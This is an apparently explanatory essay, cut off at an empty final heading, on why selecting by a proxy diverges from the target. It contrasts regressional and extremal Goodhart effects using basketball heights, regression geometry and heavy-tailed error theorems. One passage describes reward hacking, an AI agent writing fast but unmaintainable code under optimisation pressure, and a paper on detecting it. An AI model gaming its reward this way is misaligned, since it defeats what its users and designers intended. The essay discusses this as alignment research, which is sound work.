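# Why proxies fail at the extremes: constant relationships and relationships that change

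## Two explanations for why the best on a measure is rarely the best overall

People often choose by a quantity they can measure because the thing they want is hard to observe. A university uses test scores, a donor uses estimates of lives saved per dollar, and a basketball scout with no other information might use height. The measured quantity is the *proxy* (U), and the thing they want is the *target* (V). Choosing by a useful proxy gives better-than-average results, but the case with the highest proxy value seldom has the highest target value. People often confuse two explanations for this. The relationship between proxy and target may be imperfect but the same at all values, or it may change at high values.

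Basketball has examples of both explanations. Russell Westbrook, the Most Valuable Player of the National Basketball Association (NBA) in 2017, is an example of the ordinary mismatch. He stood about 6'3" (some listings say 6'4") in a league where the average is around 6'7". Height helps in basketball, and his success is consistent with that because he had a great deal of the other qualities that win games.

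Robert Wadlow was the tallest man on reliable record, at 2.72 metres (8'11"), according to Guinness World Records' *Tallest man ever*. An overactive pituitary gland kept him growing into adulthood. He walked with leg braces, had little feeling in his legs and feet, and died at 22 of a septic blister from a badly fitted brace. A scout who predicted Wadlow's skill from the pattern among ordinary players would have been badly wrong because the usual link between height and skill does not apply to a body like his, not because he was unlucky in his coordination or training.

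### Terms, with height as the example

*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. Height and basketball skill have a positive correlation well short of 1. The *standard deviation* is, roughly, the typical distance of a value from the average. American men average about 5'10" with a standard deviation of about three inches, and the average NBA player is about three standard deviations taller. Heights roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in which about one man in 740 is taller than the average NBA player. That is still tens of thousands of young American men, and the league has about 450 places.

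Wadlow's height was about twelve standard deviations above the mean. The same bell curve would put fewer than one man in 10³³ at that height, so we would expect none in any population that has ever lived. The bell curve describes heights produced by many small influences on growth adding up, and his height had a different cause.

The average skill of men at each height forms the *average-target curve*. Statisticians call it the regression function and write it E[V | U = u]. Individual men scatter above and below the curve. In a *constant relationship*, the same rule links height and skill at every height. In the simplest case, the curve is a straight line with equal scatter throughout. In a *changed relationship*, the rule that fits ordinary heights fails at extreme ones, because the curve flattens or turns down, or because the extreme values come from a different mechanism, as Wadlow's height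 did.

The last term is *error* (X). Suppose the scout turns each man's height into a skill rating (U) on the same scale as true skill (V). The rating is true skill plus an error, U = V + X. The error is large and positive for a tall man with poor coordination, and negative for Westbrook. Choosing the highest ratings favors both high skill and large positive errors, so the true skill of the men at the top of the list is on average lower than their ratings, though still higher than that of the men further down.

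All of this concerns choosing among men as they are. A team that drafts a seven-footer is selecting for height, and it gets some extra skill along with the height. Putting a guard in platform shoes causes him to be taller but adds no skill.

Over the range of heights that scouts meet, the link appears to be quite steady. Seth Stephens-Davidowitz, who studied the backgrounds of NBA players, estimated in the Star Tribune's *'Rags-to-riches' isn't common* that each additional inch almost doubles a man's chance of reaching the league. When the interviewer in WBUR's *Can ZIP Codes Predict NBA Success?* (2013) suggested that every inch lost cuts the chance in half, he agreed that this was true "basically throughout the height distribution". The estimate describes the chance of a career, which is only loosely related to skill, and because the ratio is constant, the relationship would not plot as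 a straight line. But the same ratio applies to short and tall men, with no sign that extra height stops helping at around 6'9".

The rule also cannot hold at every height. Doubling the chance for each of the 37 inches from 5'10" to 8'11" multiplies it by about 137 billion, so even if a man of average height had only one chance in ten million, Wadlow's chance would be well over 100 percent. The estimate must therefore fail somewhere below his height, whatever the physiology, and a scout cannot work out where from the estimate alone.

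### "Too much of a good thing"

In a 2014 essay, "Why the tails come apart", Gregory Lewis asked which of the two explanations applies. He had noticed the pattern in several places. Many thousands of American men are taller than the average NBA player but do not play in the NBA. The players with the fastest tennis serves on record were not the best players of their time. The richest people tend to be very clever, but their wealth is much more exceptional than their intelligence.

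One possible explanation, Lewis wrote, is that more is not always better. A measure can correlate with success across a whole population even if the relationship reverses at the top. Perhaps great height makes a player less agile, or work on a faster serve takes time from the rest of a tennis player's game, or extremely high intelligence carries a greater risk of mental illness that gets in the way of earning. In each case, the relationship between the measure and success would change at the extreme. Lewis guessed that hidden trade-offs of this kind are common.

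He objected that the pattern is too widespread for explanations based on excess to account for all of it. The tallest people are not the heaviest, the smartest parents do not have the smartest children, and the fastest runners are not the best footballers. It would be strange if each of these pairs needed its own explanation based on excess. He found a more general cause. Other things matter besides the proxy, and far more people are near the top of any scale than at the very top, so some of those near the top will be exceptional in those other things. This is enough to explain why the tallest are not the best, even if being tall has no disadvantage.

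This argument is good, but people can easily infer too much from it. If a loose but constant relationship already produces the mismatch, then the mismatch alone is not evidence for or against a trade-off. Very tall players may well be less agile, but finding out requires looking at very tall players, since we would expect a shorter man to win the award either way. One reader thanked Lewis for showing that the supposed trouble with very high intelligence was probably a statistical effect rather than too much of a good thing, but Lewis had shown only that it could be a statistical effect.

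### Goodhart's law and its four types

The mismatch has since become part of the wider discussion of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Marilyn Strathern with the more popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

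Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting on a proxy also selects for its error, as when a scout drafts by height and misses Westbrook. In *extremal Goodhart*, selection reaches a region where the old link between proxy and target no longer holds, as with Wadlow. In *causal Goodhart*, someone raises the proxy without affecting the target, as with the platform shoes. *Adversarial Goodhart* requires other people with their own aims, such as aspiring professionals who lie about their height.

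The regressional and extremal types correspond to the two explanations. Regressional Goodhart occurs when selection acts on a constant but loose relationship, and extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches the part of the range where the relationship has changed. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* that both can arise from selection alone, with nobody intervening in the system.

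### How the two get mixed up

The name "Goodhart effect" causes part of the confusion. Goodhart wrote about a regularity that collapses, and Manheim and Garrabrant define every Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. But in their simple model of the regressional type, the metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, and the noise has the same distribution at every value. The relationship in that model was imprecise from the start, and selection exposes this imprecision without causing a collapse.

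*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional type is not Goodhart's law. If seven-footers are better at basketball on average than men of 6'3", then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse at the top of the range. The paper is right that the relationship doesn't change, but it perhaps understates the practical problem, because a scout who takes the ratings at face value will still overestimate his team.

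In MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, Abram Demski and Garrabrant describe drafting a team on height alone, and warn that anyone who expects the general trend to hold as strongly for the selected players will be predictably disappointed. If the general trend means the average-target curve, then in a constant relationship it holds for those players exactly as it does for everyone else, though even a careful account like this one can seem to say that it weakens among the tall. A scout who uses the curve will be right about the selected players on average. The disappointment comes from treating a high rating as if it contained no error. This reading fits Demski and Garrabrant's remedy, which is to estimate skill by a method that allows for the noise in the proxy, so that the predictable disappointment goes away. For the extremal type, they compare the problem to extrapolation, and *Embedded Agency*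 (2019), a paper version of the same material, adds that the sharp change in behaviour makes the problem harder to anticipate.

Lewis made a similar mistake in an early wording of the essay, writing that these relationships weaken far along the right tail. A reader replied that the tail is not special. The correlation within any narrow band of heights, whether from the middle or the top, is weaker than in the whole population, because narrowing the band removes most of the variation in height but leaves the scatter in skill unchanged.

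Garrabrant illustrates the extremal type with an abstract example in which the proxy and target follow a correlated bell-shaped distribution, except that no point can lie outside a large circle around the centre. If you draw a few points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, it will tend to have a good target value too. As you draw more points, both values improve for a while. But if you draw an enormous number, the point you keep will be at the far edge of the circle on the proxy axis, where the target is only average.

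A reader said that this was almost exactly the picture in Lewis's essay, where a scatter plot of two correlated quantities forms an ellipse whose rightmost point is not its highest. He would have classified Lewis's effect as extremal, and he asked whether the extremal type was just a special case of the regressional type in which the ellipse is a circle.

Garrabrant answered that it was not, but that nobody can separate the two completely, because the regressional effect is always present. Without the circular boundary, the points still form an ellipse, and the point with the highest proxy value is still usually not the one with the highest target value, which is the regressional effect. The boundary adds a second effect, in which mild selection on the proxy finds a high target value but very strong selection finds a low one. The average-target curve is a straight line that keeps rising for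 the ellipse, but it bends back down near the edge of the circle. Both pictures have a rightmost point that is not the highest, so the difference is visible only in the averages.

Others have drawn the line between regressional and other failures in the wrong place. One commenter on a later post described a regressional failure as a signal that stops working as soon as anyone optimises for it. The commenter's example was an empty email inbox, which is a fair sign of finished work until its owner sets up a filter that deletes everything. Like the platform shoes, this is a causal failure. The post itself placed regressional effects inside the normal range of experience and extremal effects outside it. This is right about extremal effects as a rule of thumb, but regressional error continues beyond the normal range.

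The confusion persists in current work on AI. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the four types as a distinction between "benign proxy drift" and optimisation that targets the gap between proxy and goal. The word "drift" suggests a changing relationship, so it is a poor fit for cases where the relationship stays constant.

Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) go further in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*. Their paper is about reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well by means that its users or designers would not have accepted. They define the regressional type as a correlation that holds on the training distribution but degrades under optimisation pressure. Their example is an instruction to make code fast. With normal effort, fast code tends to be well engineered, but under enough pressure the agent writes code that is fast and impossible to maintain.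 They define the extremal type as beginning where more optimisation makes the outcome worse. Both definitions describe a relationship that changes, by weakening in the regressional type and reversing in the extremal type, so neither covers a relationship that stays constant.

None of this affects their detector, which does not depend on the definitions. But the labels matter, as Belenky and colleagues argue, because each type calls for a different remedy. For a purely regressional problem, Garrabrant advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, since it is the best bet even if it will fall short of its score. For an extremal problem, he advises stopping at a high value that is still within the familiar range. Someone who labeled the unmaintainable code "regressional" and followed Garrabrant's advice for that type would keep asking for faster code.

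## Divergence when the relationship is linear and constant

Garrabrant's advice to keep choosing the highest proxy value follows from the simplest model of a constant relationship. The model *standardises* the proxy and the target, measuring each in standard deviations from its own average, so a value of 4 means four standard deviations above average. It also assumes that the two are *jointly normal*, meaning that each of them, and any weighted sum of them, follows a bell curve. A scatter plot of many such cases is an oval cloud, which a single number, the correlation r, describes completely.

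### The average target at each proxy value

The average-target curve takes only a few steps to derive. Subtract some multiple c of the proxy from the target, which leaves the remainder V − cU. Its covariance with the proxy (the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations) is r − c, which is zero when c equals r. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so V − rU has the same distribution at every proxy value. Its average is 0 and its variance is 1 − 2r² + r², or 1 − r². Adding rU back gives

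V = r·U + √(1 − r²)·Z,

where Z follows a standard bell curve and is independent of U. (The idea of subtracting and adding back comes from a footnote in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*.) The average target at proxy value u is therefore r·u, a straight line, and the scatter around it is √(1 − r²) everywhere.

For a strong proxy (r = 0.8), a case with a proxy value of 4 has an expected target value of 3.2, with a scatter of 0.6. The target also reaches 4 only if Z is at least (4 − 3.2)/0.6, or 1.33, which happens about 9 percent of the time.

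The same holds for the scout's rating, U = V + X. If true skill has a standard deviation of 1 point and the error has one of 0.75, the rating has a standard deviation of 1.25 and a correlation of 0.8 with skill. A rating four standard deviations above the mean is 5 points above it, and on average 3.2 of those points are skill and 1.8 are error. For a rating 2.5 points above the mean, the averages are 1.6 and 0.9. Error makes up 36 percent of the excess in both cases, so each point above the mean is as reliable a sign of skill in a top rating as in a moderately good one.

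Family heights show a similar pattern. The textbook chapter *Regression* uses 179 pairs of fathers and sons from data that the Victorian scientist Francis Galton collected. Fathers of about 72 inches were 1.1 standard deviations taller than the average father, but their sons averaged only 0.49 standard deviations above the average son. The ratio of the second figure to the first is close to the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights, which is a little under a half. The average heights of sons whose fathers were taller or shorter than this are consistent with a straight line. Galton called the tendency of sons to be nearer the average "regression", and regressional Goodhart takes its name from it.

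### Why the correct line looks too flat

In an oval cloud of points, the line that gives the average target for each proxy value is flatter than the cloud's long axis, though many people expect the two to match. In standardised units, the long axis is at 45 degrees for any positive correlation, so it predicts a target of 4 for a proxy of 4, which is too high.

An ellipse through points of equal density in the cloud shows why. Its equation is u² − 2ruv + v² = k, where k is constant. A vertical slice at proxy value u meets the ellipse at two heights, which are r·u plus and minus the same amount, so the middle of the slice is at r·u, on the average-target line. Moving the slice to the right shrinks it until only the rightmost point of the ellipse is left. The average-target line therefore passes through that point, which lies below the long axis. With r = 0.8 and a proxy of 4, the 9 percent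 of cases whose targets reach 4 lie on or above the long axis, and the other 91 percent lie below it.

Galton found this geometry in his data on 930 adult children and their parents. *Orthogonal and Linear Regressions and Pencils of Confocal Quadrics* (2022) recounts that he drew lines through equal entries in his table and noticed that they formed concentric ellipses. He then saw, according to *Elliptical Insights* (Friendly, Monette and Fox, 2013), that the averages in one direction ran through the points where the ellipses have vertical tangents, and the averages in the other direction ran through the points with horizontal tangents.

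Cases with a proxy value of 4 have an average target of 3.2, and cases with a target of 4 have an average proxy value of 3.2, so there are two lines of averages. The long axis lies between them because it is symmetric in proxy and target. It summarizes the cloud's shape well, but it is the wrong line for predicting the target from the proxy.

Even experts get this wrong. In *Straight Line Through Data*, the numerical analyst Nick Trefethen recalls fitting a line to noisy data by least squares, the standard method, which minimises the vertical distances from the points to the line. He expected the line to be at 45 degrees, but it was much flatter, and the few mathematician friends he showed it to did not see why either. He explains that a value of 4 on one axis makes a large value on the other likely, but not one as large as 4.

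In *Eye Fitting Straight Lines in the Modern Era*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2022) repeated a 1981 experiment by Mosteller and colleagues. They asked 35 volunteers to draw trend lines through scatter plots with a mouse, whereas the 1981 participants used a line etched on a transparent sheet. In both experiments, people's lines were closer in slope to the long axis of the points than to the least-squares line. In the 2022 experiment, this was clearest for the noisier plots, where the long axis and the least-squares line are furthest apart.

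In *Beware of Validation by Eye* (Braun, Chang, Gleicher and colleagues, 2024), 64 people tilted a line until it seemed to fit the points. They made it too steep for both rising and falling trends, and on average slightly steeper than even the long axis of the point cloud. Another 46 people judged lines already drawn on the plot. More than half the time, they accepted lines that were too steep, even at the largest deviation tested. Showing the vertical distances between the points and the line reduced the bias.

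People may see the cloud as a single tilted object. Ciccione and Dehaene (2026), in *The Neural Bases of Graphical Perception*, scanned the brains of 20 volunteers and found that judging whether a scatter plot rises or falls activates a region also involved in judging the orientation of objects such as forks. The volunteers judged only the direction of the trend, so the scans are indirect evidence about why people misjudge its steepness.

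Because of this bias, people may mistake a constant relationship for one that changes. If they expect targets to lie along the long axis, they will find that the actual averages fall further below it as the proxy rises, even though the relationship is the same straight line throughout.

### Lewis's two-factor model

In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis explains the mismatch without using ellipses. He imagines that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent, matter equally and follow bell curves. More intelligence always helps, and the most intelligent people are on average as conscientious as everyone else, so the model has no hidden trade-off.

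Suppose ten people are at least four standard deviations above average in intelligence. Lewis estimates that around 500 are then at +3 or above (the exact figure for a bell curve is about 430). The ten should be roughly average in conscientiousness, and we would not expect any of so few to reach +2. But among several hundred people at +3 in intelligence, someone will probably be very conscientious too.

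*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives formulas for the expected highest value among any number of draws from a bell curve. The table below uses these formulas to extend Lewis's comparison to lower levels of intelligence. For simplicity, we treat everyone at or above a level as being exactly at it.

| Intelligence | Number of people | Expected highest conscientiousness | Expected highest total |
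|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 10 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| +3 | 430 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| +2 | 7,200 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| +1 | 50,000 | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Going from +4 to +3 lowers intelligence by one point but raises the highest conscientiousness by about 1.5 points, because the group at +3 is 43 times as large. Going from +3 to +2 lowers intelligence by another point but raises the highest conscientiousness by only about 0.8. So the richest person tends to be very intelligent, but not the most intelligent. These figures imply a population of about 316,000, in which the richest person's intelligence would average about 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and the most intelligent person's would be about 4.6 above it.

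Lewis also gives a geometric version of the argument, but it contains a slip. He writes that with an R-square of 0.5, +4 on a factor corresponds to an expected +2 on the outcome. He should have multiplied by the correlation, which is the square root of R-square. His two-factor model has an R-square of exactly 0.5, so its correlation is about 0.71, and people at +4 in intelligence have an expected wealth of +2.8. The slip exaggerates the divergence, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.

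The number of cases matters as much as the strength of the correlation. According to simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, the top case out of ten on one measure has an even chance of also being top on the other when the correlation is about 0.78. With a hundred cases, that takes a correlation of about 0.91. For any correlation below 1, the chance falls towards zero as the number of cases grows. The essay therefore warns against arguing that a trait doesn't matter because the person with the most of it is not the most successful. In a large enough population, we would expect them to be different people even with a correlation of 0.9999.

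### The highest proxy is still the best bet

At proxy value u, the target falls short of the proxy by (1 − r)·u on average. With r = 0.8, the model predicts the following:

| Proxy | Average target | Average shortfall | Scatter | Chance that the target is at least as high as the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 25% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 9% |
| 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2% |

The proxy keeps working at high values, even though the shortfall grows and a match becomes less likely. Each extra unit of proxy still brings 0.8 units of target on average, whether the proxy is at 2 or at 6, and the average target never levels off or falls. Manheim and Garrabrant say that a divergence of this kind "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. A better metric makes it smaller, since the shortfall per unit of proxy is 1 − r.

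Because the line keeps rising, the case with the highest proxy value also has the highest expected target value. If one case has a proxy value of 4 and another has 3, the first case's expected target value is 0.8 higher, and its actual target value will be higher about 83 percent of the time.

In Lewis's model, the richest person usually comes from the larger, less intelligent group, but each member of the smaller, more intelligent group has a better chance of being the richest. If we compare only the ten people at +4 with the 430 at +3, the richest is in the larger group about three times in four. That chance is split among 430 people, so each has less than a 0.2 percent chance of being the richest, while each of the ten has about 2.5 percent. Someone who has to pick one person should therefore pick from the ten. Lewis says much the same about charities. Some charity other than the top-rated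 one may well be the best, but nobody knows which, so the top-rated one remains the best bet.

Harder selection also continues to raise the expected target value. Choosing the best of ten cases by the target itself would give an expected target value of about 1.5, and choosing by a proxy with r = 0.8 gives about 1.2. With 500 cases, the figures are about 3.0 and 2.4. The proxy achieves 80 percent of the possible gain both times. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* describes such a proxy as inefficient but "not doomed". This conclusion depends on the bell curves, because errors with other distributions can make the relationship between the proxy and the average target value nonlinear even when the mechanism is fixed.

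### Why the correlation falls in the tail

The numbers seem to support Lewis's early claim that such relationships weaken far out in the right tail. When the correlation is 0.8 in the whole population, it is only about 0.41 among cases with a proxy value above 2.

However, the slope among those cases is still 0.8, and the correlation falls only because the proxy's range is narrower, as Lewis's reader said. Above 2, the proxy's variance is about 0.11, compared with 1 in the whole population. The part of the target's variance that comes from the proxy is r² times the proxy's variance, so it falls from 0.64 to about 0.07, while the part that comes from other factors stays at 0.36. The proxy therefore accounts for 17 percent of the target's variance in the tail, down from 64 percent, and the correlation there is the square root of 0.17, or about 0.41.

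The scatter stays the same because Z is independent of the proxy, so selecting cases by the proxy alone doesn't change Z's distribution. *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination for Cutoff-Selected Single-Arm Pre-Post Studies* (2026) uses this fact to plan studies that admit only people whose first measurement is beyond a cutoff. The cutoff changes the spread of the first measurements, but not the distribution of the part of the second measurement that can't be predicted from the first.

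The correlation within a band can be even lower in the middle of the population than at the top. It is about 0.48 among the tenth of cases with the highest proxy values, but only about 0.10 among the middle tenth, from the 45th to the 55th percentile. Cases are densest near the average, so the middle tenth covers just a quarter of a standard deviation, while the top tenth covers a much wider range. The slope is 0.8 in both bands, so it is a better test of whether the relationship has changed than the correlation, which would wrongly suggest that the proxy fails worst for ordinary cases.

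The slope stays constant only if we select cases by the proxy and not by the target. *Coping with Selection Effects* (2019), a primer that uses astronomical examples, describes how a survey that detects only bright objects will include low-mass objects that are unusually bright for their mass, which distorts the apparent link between mass and brightness. In our model, keeping only cases with a target above 2 lowers the fitted slope from 0.8 to about 0.21. Professional basketball players are also selected by the target, because teams choose them largely for their skill. A short player who makes the league has to be exceptional in other ways, so height could predict skill poorly among professionals even if an extra inch helped them as much as it helps everyone else.

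## How a fixed mechanism can still produce a bent curve

The straight average-target line depends on two assumptions: the proxy is always the target plus an unrelated error, and both the target and the error follow bell curves. If we keep the first assumption and drop the second, the average target can level off as the proxy increases, or rise and then fall almost all the way back to the population average, even though the same mechanism produces the proxy at every level. This case does not clearly fit under either constant or changed relationships.

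### One garbled rating in a hundred

Suppose true skill follows a standard bell curve, and the scout's rating equals true skill plus an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A clerk then copies the ratings and garbles one in a hundred, regardless of who the player is. For the garbled ratings, the error has a standard deviation of 10.

Among the ungarbled ratings, skill and error vary equally, so on average half of any rating is skill. Among the garbled ones, the error has a hundred times the variance of skill, so skill makes up only 1/101 of the rating. The scout can't see which ratings the clerk garbled. The average skill at rating u is therefore a mixture of the two:

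E[V | U = u] = (1 − p)·u/2 + p·u/101,

where p is the chance that a rating of u is a garbled one. Bayes' rule gives p = 0.01·g(u) / (0.01·g(u) + 0.99·f(u)), where f and g are bell curves with variances of 2 and 101, the variances of ungarbled and garbled ratings.

| Rating | Chance that it is garbled | Average skill if ungarbled | Average skill if garbled | Average skill overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
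| 2 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 7% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 39% | 2.5 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 91% | 3.0 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 99.99% | 4.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

An ordinary error easily produces a rating of 2, so the clerk's mistakes hardly matter there. Few ungarbled ratings reach 4, but a rating of 4 is still far more likely to be ungarbled than garbled, and the average is only a little below the 2.0 that the straight line predicts. At 5, the average of 1.5 combines two groups, one averaging 2.5 and the other close to zero. By 6, most ratings are garbled. Among a million players, about 11 of the 990,000 ungarbled ratings are above 6, compared with about 2,750 of the 10,000 garbled ones.

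The curve peaks at about 1.9, near a rating of 4.3. A scout choosing between a player rated 4 and a player rated 6 should take the one rated 4. If he instead keeps every player rated above 3, he gets the top 2 percent, whose average skill is about 1.45. Raising the cutoff to 6 leaves the top 0.3 percent, whose average skill is about 0.13.

In this example, the same rule turns every player's skill into a rating. Very high skill is no disadvantage, and the clerk is no more careless with good players than with bad ones. The curve still bends because the mix of errors behind a rating depends on how high the rating is.

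The same arithmetic can bend the curve upward. Suppose skill and error swap places, so that the scout's error always has a standard deviation of 1 and skill has a standard deviation of 10 in one case out of a hundred. A rating of 6 then contains an average skill of 5.66 and an average error of 0.34. The highest ratings are almost entirely skill, so the scout barely needs to discount them.

### Which part has the heavier tail

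In *heavy-tailed* distributions, very large values are far more common than under a bell curve. Strictly, a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x.

Suppose skill and error add up to 10. If both follow standard bell curves, a split of 5 and 5 is e²⁵ times (about 70 billion times) as likely as 10 and 0, because each further step from zero reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa instead use distributions proportional to exp(−√|x|), where each further step reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last. This makes 10 and 0 nearly four times as likely as 5 and 5, and for a sum of 100, it makes 100 and 0 more than 60 times as likely as 50 and 50. Under these distributions, a very high score is therefore almost all skill or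 almost all error. The two are equally likely if their tails are equal, but if error is even moderately more spread out, such as twice as far from zero at each percentile, it accounts for practically every extreme score.

Thomas and Kwa proved a general theorem about this, which Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, published in its final form. The proxy is the target plus an independent error, and selection keeps every case above a cutoff. The theorem has three further conditions:

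- The target has a finite average.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high value about twice as often as a single error does. In other words, when the sum is huge, one of the two is nearly always responsible for it alone.
- The target's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. For some power p greater than 1, the chance that the target exceeds t, multiplied by tᵖ, becomes negligible next to the chance that the error exceeds t.

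As the cutoff rises, the average target value among the selected cases then returns to the population average. Thomas and Kwa call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the average is no worse than it would be without selection.

The main idea of the proof is that when the error is heavy-tailed, passing the cutoff is poor evidence about the target. With a cutoff of 10, an average player needs an error above 10 to pass, while a player who is 2 points better needs an error above 8. If the error is standard normal, errors above 8 are about 80 million times as common as errors above 10. If the error is heavy-tailed, with the chance of an error above x falling as 1/x³, they are only about twice as common. With a cutoff of 100, the same 2 points make a player just 6 percent more likely to pass, so the players who pass are hardly different from everyone else. The rest of the proof shows that two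 other ways to get a high score are too rare to matter: a moderately large target combined with a moderately large error, and a huge target alone.

A second theorem covers light-tailed errors, for which the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, shrinks to zero as t grows. Normal errors and errors with an upper limit both meet this condition. With such errors, the average target among selected cases grows without limit for any independent target that has a finite average and no upper bound.

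Exponential errors fall between the two theorems, because each extra point of error is rarer than the last by the same factor forever. For a standard normal target, this is what happens as the cutoff rises:

| Error | Average target among selected cases |
|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | Keeps rising, at about half the cutoff |
| Exponential, average 1 | Levels off at 1 |
| Power law, chance of exceeding x falling as 1/x³ | Rises at first, then returns to 0 |

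The garbled ratings meet the conditions of the second theorem because even the clerk's errors follow a bell curve, though a very wide one. Average skill therefore eventually grows without limit as the rating rises. It falls to its lowest point, about 0.08, near a rating of 7.5, and then climbs by about 0.01 per point. It returns to its earlier peak at a rating of about 190, which no scout will ever see, since it is about 19 standard deviations from the mean even for garbled ratings. The theorems describe what happens in the limit, but over the range that anyone can observe, a light-tailed error can do the same damage as a heavy-tailed one.

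### An older problem about surprising observations

Statisticians had studied this problem decades earlier in a different form. In Bayesian statistics, a *prior* distribution describes what we believe about an unknown quantity before seeing an observation, and a *posterior* distribution describes what we believe afterwards. If the prior is the distribution of skill and the observation is a rating, plotting the posterior's average against the rating gives the average-target curve. The curve's behavior at extreme ratings therefore shows how much an extreme observation should change our beliefs about skill.

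Andrade and O'Hagan (2006), in *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions*, trace the question to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and to Dennis Lindley, who suggested in 1968 that heavy-tailed distributions would make conclusions less sensitive to outliers. In 1973, Philip Dawid established conditions under which an observation stops affecting the posterior once it is far enough from everything else. Anthony O'Hagan found alternative conditions in 1979 that are easier to check. When the prior and the observation conflict, the posterior follows the one with the lighter tail, so the scout's curve bends down if the observation has the heavier tail and up if the prior does.

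Variance is normally a good guide to how much to trust a source of information, but Andrade and O'Hagan explain that when sources conflict, the heaviness of their tails is what matters. The errors in the garbled ratings, for example, have an overall variance of 1.99. If those errors were normally distributed with the same variance, a player rated 8 would have an expected skill of 2.7, but the true figure is 0.08.

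They also show that independent observations become more credible when many of them agree. Suppose a second scout, with his own error and his own careless clerk, also rates the player at 6. The expected skill rises from 0.34 to about 3.3, because two unrelated mistakes are unlikely to produce the same number. If both scouts worked from the same garbled file, the second rating would add nothing.

The return to the population average depends on the error being added to the target. Andrade and O'Hagan prove that an extreme observation is never completely rejected when the proxy is the target multiplied by a random factor. If the target follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the factor's chance of exceeding x falls as 1/x², their formula implies that the average target levels off at 3 at extreme proxy values, compared with 1 without selection. Estimates that multiply several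 uncertain numbers, as many calculations of lives saved per dollar do, may be closer to this case than to the scout's.

Most of the theory deals with fairly simple models. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review by O'Hagan and Pericchi, covers cases from a single observation to models with many parameters, but concludes that the results do not yet extend to models as complex as those in routine use.

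### When the average and the correlation disagree

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the same additive model, mostly with independent error, but they calculate the correlation between proxy and target among the cases with the highest proxy values.

Whether the proxy and target stay correlated among selected cases depends on how far errors overshoot the minimum needed to pass the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10, a case with a target value of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and a case with a target value of 1 needs an error of at least 9. If errors are normally distributed, they overshoot the higher minimum by slightly less on average, so the better case tends to end up with a slightly higher proxy value. The correlation therefore stays positive, but it falls very slowly towards zero as selection becomes stricter, which is the familiar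 effect of a narrow range.

When exponential errors exceed a cutoff, they exceed it by the same amount on average, however high the cutoff is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang pair these errors with a target spread evenly between 0 and 1. Above a cutoff of 1, the correlation is exactly zero and the average target stops changing. It stays at about 0.90 if the error averages 0.1, and at about 0.58 if the error averages 1, which is only slightly above the population average of 0.5. A plot of such data would look like saturation. A normal target, which has no upper limit, levels off in the same way, so the limit on the target is not the cause.

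Power-law errors exceed a higher threshold by a larger average amount. If the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, errors above 10 average 15, and errors above 9 average 13.5. Among cases with a proxy value above 10, those with a target of 0 need an error above 10, so their proxy values average 15. Those with a target of 1 need an error above only 9, so their proxy values average 14.5. A higher proxy value therefore goes with a lower target among the top scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that this correlation can be as low as about −1/2. They call this the *strong* form of Goodhart's law and describe further maximisation as harmful to the goal.

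Extreme selection is harmful compared with milder selection. In the model, as selection gets stronger, the average value of the target rises, falls sharply, and ends where it would have been with no selection. The correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers also returns from negative values to zero. A negative correlation among the top scorers therefore does not mean they are worse than average.

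This model implies a rough limit on how selective to be. When the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half can be counterproductive. Even at 0.99, keeping less than the top 14 percent can be. If the two were jointly normal with the same correlations, choosing the single highest score would be best. A correlation computed over the whole population doesn't distinguish these two cases, so whether the limit applies depends on the assumption about the tails.

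The result also depends on the goal's tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider cases where both the goal and the error have power-law tails. If the goal's tail is lighter, the proxy may not fail until selection is much stronger. In one of their examples, it fails only when selection keeps about one case in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top scores approaches 1.

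One of their findings doesn't fit this pattern. For an error that follows a log-normal distribution (one whose logarithm is normal), their computer calculations suggest that the average target rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They have no proof of this and warn that the numbers may be unreliable. But a log-normal error is subexponential and their target can't exceed 1, so the first of Kwa and colleagues' two theorems applies, and the average must eventually return to 0.5 even if it does rise a second time.

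### No worse than no selection

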